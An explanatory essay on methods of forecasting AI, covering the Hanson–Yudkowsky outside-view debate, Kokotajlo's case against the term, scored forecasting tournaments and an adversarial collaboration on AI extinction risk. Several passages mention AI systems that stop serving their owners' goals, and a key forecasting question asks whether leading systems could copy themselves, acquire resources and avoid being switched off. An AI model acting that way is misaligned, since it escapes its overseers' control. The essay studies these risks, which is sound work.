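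Hanson gave his rule for choosing abstractions in *Test Near, Apply Far*, where he wrote that "far is just the wrong place to try new things." New theories are very easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar subjects, where they can check the results, before applying them to remote ones. For example, if an astronomer explains the great voids in distant space with a new kind of matter, other astronomers will want to find some of it nearby.

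Yudkowsky asked how this rule would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, using only abstractions that somebody could have tested beforehand. Hanson admitted that some hypothetical observers might not have had enough evidence to make a decent forecast. This concession matters because the rule could fail in the same way with AI. But it doesn't show that untested abstractions would have done any better, and the observers would have had many of those to choose from.

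Several abstractions can also fit the same past data. In *Underconstrained Abstractions*, Yudkowsky listed three readings of Moore's law, in which chips improve with time, with growing investment, or with the amount of thinking that researchers do. Time, investment and thinking all increased together, so the record fits all three readings. They lead to different predictions only when something makes researchers think faster, which is the situation the forecast is about.

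Yudkowsky then asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have gone differently if computers in 1970 could already run a researcher as capable as a human, and which well-tested abstractions would answer that. Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which uses a standard model in which productivity rises with practice. Yudkowsky read it and objected that it had computers making labour cheaper but never considered minds that think faster than people. He asked by what criterion this model counted as tested when an equally simple one with faster researchers did not. Hanson explained that economists usually start with a single quantity of labour, which combines the number of workers with their hours, training and speed. He agreed that it would be reasonable to let research depend on speed differently.

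Hanson's abstractions had therefore passed many more tests than Yudkowsky's, but none of the tests involved workers who could think faster than people. Even Moore's law, which belongs near the outside end of Hanson's continuum, had been tested only on chips that human engineers designed. In the comments on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky asked whether a forecaster should automatically win by using abstractions closer to the surface. Hanson suggested comparing the abstractions' reliability and track records, and asked Yudkowsky to say which details the words "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out. Comparing track records is fair, but nobody had one for the case they were arguing about.

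A simple model can also bias a forecast. Yudkowsky argued that an owner of computing power could use it to run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones, and that Hanson's forecasts included only the first option. Ten people working for ten years usually achieve more than a hundred people working for one year, and no number of chimpanzees can do a scientist's job. If the options Hanson left out are more productive, his estimates of growth will be too low. In response to a draft, Hanson said that leaving something out of a model does not mean considering it negligible, since every model leaves out something important. Yudkowsky accepted this but thought the direction of the error was predictable in this case.

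In *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, Hanson gave an example of bias in the other direction. He imagined a company that studies a wide range of models of demand for its product. In about half of them demand barely grows, and in the other half it explodes. The company tells investors that even a 0.1% chance of explosive growth would justify a million dollars. Hanson objected that very few million-dollar investments have ever returned billions, however common explosive growth may be among the models. He was criticizing Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving AI would either stall or race ahead, with little chance of anything in between. Hanson uses the outside view well here, because he checks a theory against how often theories of that type come true, which doesn't require a precise match for AI.

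Yudkowsky conceded that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data and leave plenty of room for error, but he denied that this made a reference class the better choice.

### The bomb and the growth record

The essay *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* sides with Yudkowsky in response to a later post by Hanson. Hanson had again used past growth transitions to predict that the next one would last roughly a decade. He argued that this would be long enough for ordinary testing to reveal AI systems that had stopped serving their owners' goals.

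The essay considers whether a single 100-megaton nuclear bomb, dropped on New York by accident, would cause human extinction. A sensible person would work out how much energy the bomb releases and what happens to the world after losing a region 300 miles wide. Nobody would object that economic transitions have always taken years, whereas a bomb acts in minutes. The essay suggests that there is no rule for ignoring the growth record when forecasting the bomb's effects but using it for AI. It suggests that people instead work through the mechanism first, then call the trend relevant if it roughly agrees with their answer. On this account, the planning fallacy shows only that people should correct for a known bias, not that trends should generally override reasoning about mechanisms.

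The example shows that somebody has to understand the mechanism, at least roughly, to know whether a trend applies. It is a much weaker argument for any particular forecast about AI. Physicists have tested nuclear weapons and can calculate the energy of an explosion, so they can take the precise inside view that Fermi had. A forecaster who reasons about the mechanism of an intelligence explosion has no comparable tests or calculations.

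A commenter, evidently Hanson, made a similar point. He wrote that the essay criticized his way of estimating rates from history but offered no other, and appealed only to uncertainty. The author replied that very effective planning programs are probably quite simple, so the path to the first one need not be long, and that computer science can establish facts about the future that historical trends cannot. Hanson's estimate of a decade may be badly wrong, but the reply gives no rate either, so someone who has to judge how much time there will be for testing still gets no alternative estimate from the essay.

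### What would count against the argument

By 2026 critics were complaining that no observation could refute the claim that AI is different. In their account, a believer answers a historical base rate by saying that superintelligence lies outside every past sample, and answers an obstacle by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around it. The believer also rejects existing AI systems as counterevidence, because they are not yet the systems the claim concerns. The critics add that historians still disagree about causes even when they have full archives, for example about how much the internet contributed to economic growth, so people should expect to do worse when they reason about the causes of events that have not happened.

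This warning about a habit of argument is reasonable, but it would apply equally to anyone who predicted something new from its causes, including Fermi just before his reactor first sustained a chain reaction. A defender of the claim can also argue that the history of electricity and television is very weak evidence about whether AI will do all human mental work, because neither technology had a mechanism for doing so. The claim should be judged by whether the person making it will say in advance what would count against it.

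In his December 2008 essay *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, included in his collection with Hanson, Yudkowsky listed outcomes that his analysis did not allow. One was an AI that improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very clever person and then gets stuck. Another was an AI that its programmers push smoothly to human level and somewhat beyond, without an intelligence explosion. He thought a different outcome was possible but unlikely, and said it would count against him to some degree. In it, programmers who only partly understand what they are doing build a system that performs many tasks very well but cannot redesign itself, and its abilities rise fairly smoothly because people keep improving it.

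The argument could be refuted, but the clearest tests would come only after AI had passed human level. That may be too late to help someone worried about losing control of such a system. The unlikely result is easier to check. AI systems since 2008 have improved mostly because people built larger and better ones, which looks more like that result than like a program rewriting itself from a low level. By Yudkowsky's own standard, this is modest evidence against his picture of how AI would develop, but not against the simpler claim that faster researchers would speed up research.

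Events in 2026 partly test that claim. Some laboratories report that AI now writes most of their code, yet general indices of AI capability show no clear further acceleration this year. If coding limited the pace of AI research, automating most of the coding should have produced a large and visible speed-up.

The simplest explanation is that other things limit the pace, such as choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to finish and obtaining enough computing power to run them. AI would then be much like the computers that Intel's engineers used, which helped with the work but didn't set its speed. Yudkowsky's argument would still apply to AI that replaced the researchers. But the result also supports the last row of the table, in which work that nobody has sped up comes to determine the doubling time.

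Other readings of this evidence are less discouraging for those who expect an explosion. A new model takes time to train, so this year's help with coding may show up only in later systems. AI assistance may also already be offsetting a rise in difficulty that would otherwise have slowed progress. On an index of capability, this would look the same as assistance that has no effect. The test Yudkowsky proposed for chips would distinguish the two by giving some researchers the latest AI tools, limiting others to older ones, and comparing how much progress each group makes with the same computing power.

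## How "outside view" came to mean many things

By about 2020, people arguing about AI used "outside view" for much more than forecasting from a reference class. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gives an example in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). Someone had told him that because nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in capability once AI reaches human level), any attempt to understand one must use outside-view considerations. He thought this was backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

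Two years earlier, Kokotajlo had summarised the research on good forecasting and urged people to use the outside view far more. He now thought the term did more harm than good, and recommended that people "taboo" it, that is, stop saying it and describe what they are doing in more specific words.

### Kokotajlo's two lists

Kokotajlo listed what he had heard people call outside and inside views, relying on a "fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations with dozens of people".

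| Called an outside view | Called an inside view |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | A detailed model of causes |
| Trend extrapolation | Any model at all |
| Averaging several methods, with weights chosen by intuition | Intuition from imagining the case in detail |
| Correcting for a bias, in oneself or in others | Trend extrapolation with an argument for using that trend |
| Deferring to many people | Deferring to a few trusted people |
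| Distrusting ideas that sound strange | Drawing on expertise in the subject |
| Priors, including ones based only on a hunch | |
| Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model | Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model |

Cotra's 2020 model estimates how much computing power it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain, and predicts that AGI will arrive when that much is available. Its median date was 2050. Kokotajlo explained that the model looks like an inside view compared with simply extrapolating economic growth, but like an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He accepted that some pattern might connect the items on each list, but he thought he could shuffle them all into new lists and find several distinctions at least as principled.

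His first complaint was that the label hides how good an argument is. When someone told him that an outcome was unlikely on the outside view, he would ask what they meant. Sometimes they had a reference class with data, like the ones Davidson used for AGI, but others only meant that the idea sounded weird.

The label had also encouraged a bad recipe for forecasting, in which people used some outside-view methods, added inside-view methods only if they were experts, and weighted the results by intuition. People credited this recipe to the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose forecasting tournaments had helped make the outside view popular. In the comments on his essay, Kokotajlo explained that Tetlock instead tells forecasters to break a question into parts, look for a base rate for each part, adjust cautiously for the details, and then seek out other perspectives and repeat. Breaking up a question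 already takes a rough model of the subject, and Tetlock wants everyone to make the adjustments, not only experts. Kokotajlo allowed that the popular recipe probably beats raw intuition, since it makes people think for longer. But he knew of no evidence that dividing methods into "outside" and "inside" works better than dividing them in some other way.

Kokotajlo's most serious charge was that people credit weaker methods with the good record of reference class forecasting. Suppose a forecaster suspects that people interested in AI tend to expect it too soon, and makes their own forecast later to compensate. They choose the size of the correction by intuition and do not look for biases in the other direction. The planning-fallacy experiments instead tested whether consulting past cases corrects a bias, so calling this adjustment an outside view wrongly suggests that those experiments support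 it. Kokotajlo guessed, without counting, that only 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class, so the figure reflects only his impression of how common the problem was.

He was objecting to the words, and wrote that he loved both reference classes and trend extrapolation. He said every method on the two lists is the right one in some situation, even distrust of strange ideas. He considered asking people to return to the original meaning of "outside view", but thought it would be too hard to police. He suggested using several other terms instead. "Analogy" would cover comparisons with a few cases or with cases that are not very similar. An "independent impression" would be what someone believes before deferring to anyone, and a "wild guess" would be a number that might have been different if the same person had given it the day before.

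### Four practices and the evidence for them

Four of the practices on the first list are especially common in arguments about AI, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

Davidson's use of reference classes for AGI comes close to counting past cases, a practice that the planning-fallacy experiments support for familiar, repeated tasks. By Kokotajlo's definition, most reference classes proposed for AI, including Hanson's growth transitions, are analogies. They may still be informative, but the experiments do not show that they are.

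The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo helped write, contains a simple example of extending a trend. In late 2025 the leading AI companies had a combined revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. At that rate it would reach $100 trillion, close to the output of the world economy, around the end of 2031. But the group acknowledges that every earlier technology sector that grew this quickly eventually levelled off. So extending the trend and counting past cases lead to opposite forecasts of the same quantity, although people call both methods outside views.

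The AI Futures Project's best guess is that extrapolating trends has a better historical record than intuition alone. It was particularly impressed by early forecasts that compared the growth of computing power with the needs of a human brain, which it thought had held up well against what others at the time would probably have said. This is a lenient standard. One of those forecasters, the roboticist Hans Moravec, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and by 1999 had moved the date to 2040. Yudkowsky described a more cautious use of trends in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay at the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that good forecasters take a line that has been straight for 20 years, extend it by another five, and remember that straight lines sometimes break.

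The case for deferring to a majority is that averaging people's answers partly cancels their errors if those errors are independent. *P(doom) is a Dumb Meme*, a LessWrong essay from June 2026, shows how this can go wrong. One person guesses that a jar holds 1,000 beans. An expert who would have guessed 5,000 sees the first answer and writes down 3,000. This may be sensible for the expert, but it lowers the average of the two answers from 3,000 to 2,000, because the first person's opinion now carries three-quarters of the weight. Forecasters who read one another's estimates of AI risk have the same problem.

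Someone who wants to defer to experts about AI also has to choose which experts. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. A combination of forecasting markets gave even odds of AGI by 2030, and the most optimistic AI companies spoke of 2027 or 2028. The project found nothing close to a consensus, and thought that most of the experts had not considered the question in much depth. Choosing a group of experts is therefore a lot like choosing a reference class, and can move the forecast by decades.

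Distrust of strange ideas has the least evidence behind it. Kokotajlo's example is a person who asks how sure anyone can be about AI when the subject sounds like science fiction or doomsday cult literature. One participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion defended this distrust as a form of reference class forecasting. The participant argued that a reader can dismiss a stranger's flyer claiming that the government is hoarding entangled particles that help to treat cancer, without knowing any quantum mechanics, because nearly all such flyers are wrong. The participant conceded that Tetlock's studies might offer little evidence about this habit, since the forecasters in them had probably almost never used it.

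The flyer is a good example because people have seen many flyers and know roughly how reliable they are. Warnings about AI come partly from the researchers who build it, and nobody in this debate has counted how often strange forecasts from people in that position come true. Without such a count, a forecaster who distrusts an idea for sounding strange is guessing the base rate.

### Yudkowsky on modesty

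In his criticism of the popular recipe, Kokotajlo referred readers to Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. In it, Yudkowsky argues against what he calls modesty, a reluctance to trust one's own reasoning over the judgment of experts, markets or the average case. He thinks people may work out where a particular institution is likely to go wrong, and may even conclude that they have a better monetary policy than the Bank of Japan, as long as they check such conclusions against events and accept the result. He does not claim that anyone can outdo the experts all the time.

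Yudkowsky gives the example of a founder whose product he disguises as "snowshoes". The founder did not expect his company to outgrow the average firm in a related industry, disguised as "flippers". Yudkowsky pointed out that customers used the two products quite differently, and asked how many of the snowshoes already in use would be worth replacing with the new kind. The founder thought this question was too much like optimism or fantasy. In Yudkowsky's view, relying on the industry average had stopped the founder from thinking about why anyone would buy the product, which a company needs to know even to match that average.

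Yudkowsky met similar resistance when he asked to predict the results of AI experiments before seeing them. The other person seemed to think he was proposing to trust a theory instead of running the experiment. Yudkowsky answered that a theory has to make its predictions in advance, or the experiment cannot count against it.

He warned that his accounts of these conversations were unfair and biased, and a few anecdotes cannot show how common the habit is. He also admitted that avoiding theories may protect people who can't give one up when it fails. But the snowshoe example identifies a real mistake. The size of the average flipper company is useful evidence about how large a snowshoe company might become, but it doesn't remove the need to find out who needs snowshoes.

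Kokotajlo read the book as arguing that people's stated reasons for relying so heavily on outside views are unsound, and that they really do it because they worry about status and whether they are entitled to an opinion. He found this somewhat plausible but was not sure he agreed. Hanson made nearly the opposite charge, that people prefer inside views in order to show off. Both accusations are probably true of some people, but neither is a reason to think a particular forecast is wrong.

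### Objections to the ban

In a review, the LessWrong user Alex_Altair praised Kokotajlo's essay but rejected its main point. Altair had found that remembering to take the outside view often led to better predictions, and considered many of the uses on Kokotajlo's list perfectly valid. Altair argued that misuse is no reason to drop a term, since people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism" and nobody concludes that we should stop using those words. In Altair's view, tabooing a word was originally meant to remind people why the concept was useful, which doesn't require giving up the word for good. Altair would have advised people only to consider a more specific term, and to ask others what they mean by "outside view".

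Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Altair recalled that the phrase "taboo the outside view" had mostly made conversations worse, but others had told Kokotajlo that it helped. He suggested polling the community to find out who was right.

Another reader agreed that "outside view" had made Hanson's argument from growth transitions sound stronger than it was, but kept using both terms. This reader thought the methods on the first list involve finding patterns, while those on the second involve examining mechanisms. The reader found it useful to track which kind of reasoning an argument relies on, without implying that either kind was better or had scientific support. Kahneman seems to have had a similar idea, since a commenter noted that his later book *Noise* sometimes uses "statistical thinking" and "causal thinking" for the outside and inside views.

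This is the best defence of the terms, because people can indeed count cases, extend a curve, follow a majority or dismiss a flyer without knowing how anything works. Kokotajlo replied to Altair that nobody had given good evidence that what the items have in common affects how much people should trust them. The evidence for the four practices supports him on this point. His objection doesn't apply to the reader's version, which only describes an argument, but many people say "outside view" to recommend one.

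The longest exchange was on the Effective Altruism Forum, between Kokotajlo and the participant who had defended distrust of strange ideas. This participant used "outside view" for any reasoning that doesn't rely on logical deduction or a causal model of the subject. In the participant's experience, people usually made clear which outside view they meant. The worse problem, in the participant's view, was that people said "the" outside view, as if there were only one, and saying "an outside view" would fix that. The participant also thought that if people give such views too much weight, critics should argue against that rather than against the term.

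The participant also believed that most intellectuals use outside views too little, because causal arguments are more satisfying and make a person look knowledgeable, so even a poor outside view might replace something worse. Kokotajlo replied that there was some evidence that people neglect reference classes, but asked what evidence showed that they neglect the other items on the list. The participant thought Tetlock's results were evidence about those items too, though weaker the further an item was from what Tetlock had tested.

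One of the participant's examples shows both the value and the limits of the broad sense. Some people had argued that AI systems reached insect-level intelligence at about the time they reached the computing power of insects, so human-level AI should follow soon after human-level computing power. The participant was suspicious because people had made similar claims before. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that AI had reached roughly insect-level intelligence in the 1970s. Moravec made the comparison in a book around 1990, and in the 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks built a research programme on going from insect-level to human-level intelligence. Clever people seemed to find it easy to compare whatever AI existed at the time to an insect.

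Another commenter replied that Bostrom's remark was probably a quip, and that Moravec may have meant only particular behaviours, such as following a scent trail. The participant accepted the point and concluded that the earlier cases are a weaker reason for suspicion once somebody has carefully compared AI and insects. The class was still useful as evidence that a loose impression of insect-like behaviour is worth little. But both commenters had to examine the individual cases to decide how much the class counted against the newer claim.

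Yudkowsky had a different reason to doubt that the ban would work. He predicted that people would start saying "reference class forecasting" instead and keep choosing whichever class gave the answer they wanted. Kokotajlo replied that the longer phrase at least prompts listeners to ask which class the speaker is using and why it is the best one. If he is right, the new phrase would not prevent reference class tennis but would make it easier to notice.

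### What happened to the terms

The old terms are still in use, and LessWrong's reference page, *inside outside view*, presents Kokotajlo's ban as one proposal among others. But Kokotajlo has followed his own advice. The AI Futures Project sorts ways of forecasting AGI under headings such as "Trust the experts", "Intuition informed by arguments" and "Revenue extrapolation", and doesn't divide them into outside and inside views. In comments on the group's model, Kokotajlo calls it "gearsy", meaning that it spells out how its parts work, and says some people might call it "inside-viewy", a term he dislikes.

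The model is hard to classify under the old labels. It starts with a trend, published by the research organisation METR, in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. It then adjusts the trend for causes that could change it, such as slower growth in computing power or AI speeding up AI research. Finally, the forecasters adjust the result by judgment. One of them moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly because the model might contain unknown mistakes and because training data might run short. A critic who accepts the trend but distrusts the adjustments can see exactly where to object, which would be harder if the whole forecast were simply labelled an "inside view".

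P(doom) is a person's probability that AI will lead to catastrophe. *P(doom) is a Dumb Meme* links to Kokotajlo's essay but still uses "inside view" and "outside view", and gives them another meaning. Its author distinguishes a "gearsy" inside view from an outside view that takes everything into account, including other people's opinions and the author's own ignorance. The author's inside view is that doom is certain, because every attempt to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence goes well has failed. The author's outside view is considerably less bleak.

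One commenter objected that outside views need not come from averaging other people's opinions. The commenter's own came from weighing reference classes, such as modern humans meeting Neanderthals, or the first governments trying to train an army that would not stage a coup. The author admitted to being a bit sloppy. As the essay uses the terms, someone who worked out a base rate alone, without deferring to anyone, would apparently have an inside view, though Kahneman would have called it an outside view. Kokotajlo had complained about this kind of confusion five years earlier.

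The essay's main advice, which agrees with his, is that people should exchange their evidence instead of their final probabilities. Suppose a born pessimist puts the odds of extinction at 99 to 1, then learns of a promising safety technique and lowers them to 9 to 1. The new odds still sound hopeless, and anyone who defers to them mostly takes on the pessimist's temperament. Other people could instead use the elevenfold drop in the odds, which reflects what the pessimist learned from the technique.

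*You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, another LessWrong essay, does not mention the ban and uses "outside view" in its original sense. It argues that people who expect powerful AI soon still judge their own projects by base rates from before AI assistance, such as the share of start-ups that fail. According to the essay, a project with AI assistance can still fail completely, but the most it could achieve is much greater, so people should be more ambitious. The essay adds that they should hurry, because AI may later replace the people it now assists.

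Asking whether a new case still belongs with the old ones is a proper use of the method. But the essay then moves its readers into a new class, suggesting that someone designing a programming language alone now belongs with designers who have "a team of tireless engineers", without giving figures for how well such designers do. A young mathematician replied in the comments that AI tools sped up their own work by 1.25 times at most, and asked for examples of people who had managed five times or more. A few hundred answers would begin to establish a base rate.

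## What forecasting tournaments show

Scoring a method's forecasts tests it better than arguing about what to call it. In a forecasting tournament, people give probabilities for questions that will have a definite answer, such as whether an AI system will win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad by a certain year, and the organisers score the forecasts once they know what happened. Tournaments can help answer which way of forecasting is more accurate and why people who forecast AI keep disagreeing. Answering one of these questions may not help with the other, because two people can have equally good records and still disagree about what AI will do.

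### Tetlock's tournaments

Philip Tetlock is best known for his forecasting tournaments on world politics and his work with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. As Kokotajlo pointed out, Tetlock advises starting from base rates and then adjusting them.

His long-range results fit that advice. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a report by Rosenberg, Karger, Tetlock and colleagues, cites a study in which Tetlock and others scored forecasts over 25 years. On at least some types of question, experts were more accurate than simple extrapolation of base rates, so their knowledge of the subject must have helped. But they were much less accurate than they were over periods of up to two years.

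Most of the evidence comes from those shorter periods. In one competition that compared superforecasters with other participants over six years, the average question was open for 214 days. Forecasts of AI risk often run to 2100, and Rosenberg and colleagues write that nobody yet knows how much accuracy falls over so many decades. Forecasters of world politics also have many past elections and wars to count. Tetlock's results therefore support starting from a base rate when a good one exists, but whether one exists for AI is in dispute.

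### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock also works, ran a tournament on much longer-range questions from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. According to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments to see whether people who disagreed could change one another's minds.

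AI experts and superforecasters mostly could not agree on the risk from AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Experts were also more worried than superforecasters about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI.

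By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, including several about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes for four AI benchmarks.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
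| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. Their median date for the olympiad medal was 2035, while the experts' was 2030.

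If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the two columns would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But all four depended heavily on how fast large language models improved, so they may amount to one surprise counted four times. In that case the ratio is nearer 2.5 to 1, which is still a modest reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI progress.

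The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts had expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI.

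Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, and there was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, though they did not beat the trend rule.

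### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

In 2026 the institute judged from recent benchmark results that the median expert in its newer forecasts was still substantially underestimating AI progress. This error is harder to excuse than the one in 2022, because the experts had since seen several years of rapid improvement.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues made the opposite mistake. Their scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. A grading of its early predictions found that progress had been slower than predicted. The scenario gives one detailed story instead of probabilities for many, so graders can compare it with events but cannot score it the way the institute scored its tournament.

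The outside view did not always go with forecasts of AI progress that were too slow, or the inside view with forecasts that were too fast. Kokotajlo's group starts its forecasting model from a measured trend, which is an outside-view method. The institute's experts forecast progress that was too slow, even though they know how AI systems work, which should help them take an inside view.

### Why the scores do not rank the methods

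The 2022 tournament compared two groups of people, and both groups used more than one method. Superforecasters look up base rates, but they also follow the news and reason about causes. An AI expert may have a theory of how language models learn and still forecast a benchmark score by extending the line on a chart. The scores measure how well each group's combination of methods worked, so they can't be used to tell which method helped.

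The two simple rules are the only pure methods that the institute scored, and both did well. The no-change rule is about as cautious as a forecast can be, and it benefited from the choice of questions. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecaster who always predicts no change will do well in any period without a major break, and Yudkowsky's argument was about what happens during such a break.

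Extending the trend was at least as accurate as the combined judgment of all participants, but either side of the debate can cite this result, since people call trend extrapolation both an outside view and an inside view. Someone who extended a benchmark curve because curves usually continue would have made the same forecast, and received the same score, as someone who extended it because larger models learn more.

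Even those who clearly did best on these questions might not be the best at judging the risk of catastrophe. The institute compared participants' accuracy so far with their estimates of long-term risk and found that all the correlations were close to zero. The most and least accurate quarters of participants did not differ noticeably in their views on the risks by 2100. This is partly because 38 questions are too few to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. The short-term questions also leave out most of what people disagree about. An olympiad medal shows that an AI system can solve hard mathematics problems, but it is almost no evidence about whether a more capable system would try to harm anyone or whether people could stop it.

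### Bringing the two sides together

The institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and try to name evidence that would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues ran it for eight weeks in April and May 2023.

The organisers chose eleven people for the sceptical side who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the earlier tournament and had explained their reasons well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The eleven on the concerned side were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

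They disagreed about whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either extinction or a collapse so severe that, for at least a million years, the population stayed below a million or world output stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| Median for each group | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
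| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. The arguments accounted for little of the small convergence between the two sides. The last row of the table shows that the two sides disagreed about the risk of disaster itself, not just about whether a few people would survive one.

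Such small changes in belief also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to count as either.

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the disagreement:

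- The participants had not engaged with the other side's arguments or did not understand them.
- They expected different things to happen by 2030.
- They expected different things to happen in the longer run.
- They had different views of the world in general, including which kinds of argument to trust.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the 2022 tournament, some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly taken in the case for AI risk, and others that the experts had spent too much time among people who agreed with them. The collaboration gave both sides a better chance to understand each other's arguments. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on the importance of this century, and most of them attended question sessions with people who worked on AI risk. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a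 moderator, and tried to summarize that person's views.

At the end, each participant listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists mostly matched. They included the dispute over method. The concerned participants argued that base rates are hard to use for a technology that could transform the world, or when the reference class is unclear, and the sceptics named this as one of the best arguments against their own position. A concerned participant, in turn, described the sceptics as treating long theoretical arguments as a reference class whose members often turn out to be wrong.

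This is good evidence that the two sides did not disagree simply because they didn't know the arguments. It is weaker evidence against deeper misunderstandings, since a person can repeat an argument accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants said the other side had misunderstood them, and three of the eleven concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics. But each side knew why the other distrusted its method, and their forecasts still did not converge.

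### What could change their minds by 2030

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes that events might settle by 2030, and turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, the participants estimated the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much learning each answer could be expected to narrow the gap between the two forecasters in each of the 121 pairings of a sceptic with a concerned participant.

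The best of these questions asked whether, by the end of 2030, METR (which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that the leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The calculation is easiest to follow for the pair the report calls Blake and Yael, whose result was the median of the 121 pairs.

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap |
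|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance that testers find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To weight the two possible gaps, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the pair's estimates of how likely the finding was. They took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.17%. The expected gap is then

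0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

which is about one point smaller than the present gap. The report gives a reduction of 1.22 points, or 5.35%, apparently because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale and then converts the percentage back into points. On either figure, the answer to the best available question would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

The small remaining narrowing depends on testers not finding these abilities. If they do find them, both people become more worried, but Yael's forecast rises so much more than Blake's that the gap in percentage points grows. Yael also expects no change on average, because a 31.5% chance of moving to 30.5% and a 68.5% chance of moving to 19.4% average out to the current 22.9%. This is true of any consistent forecaster, since anyone who expects new evidence to lower their forecast should lower it now. The expected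 gap shrinks only because the calculation gives some weight to Blake's view that the dangerous abilities are less likely to appear.

The same rule limits how far the sceptics could expect to move. Somebody who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%. Low forecasts therefore guarantee small expected changes, whatever the question. The median sceptic would still raise the estimate tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if testers found the dangerous abilities, but put the chance of that finding at only 1%, compared with 25% for the median concerned participant.

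Averages also hide differences between pairs. The same question would remove about 23% of the disagreement between a sceptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley. It was the best question for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting a shorter version that the organisers had asked earlier. But some pairs would disagree more, because several concerned participants thought that detecting such abilities in a test would be a good sign.

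Many questions that people argue about in public turned out to matter little to the forecasts. Neither the median sceptic nor the median concerned participant would change their forecast on learning whether the American economy had grown by at least 4% a year to 2030, or whether AI had written several of the most popular phone apps. The two sides also did not disagree consistently about what AI would soon be able to do. On a question about coding by 2030, the sceptics gave 70% and the concerned participants 65%. On whether AI would solve new mathematical problems, the sceptics gave 20% and the concerned participants 10%. Their disagreement about extinction therefore did not come from a general belief among the sceptics that AI would progress slowly over the next few years.

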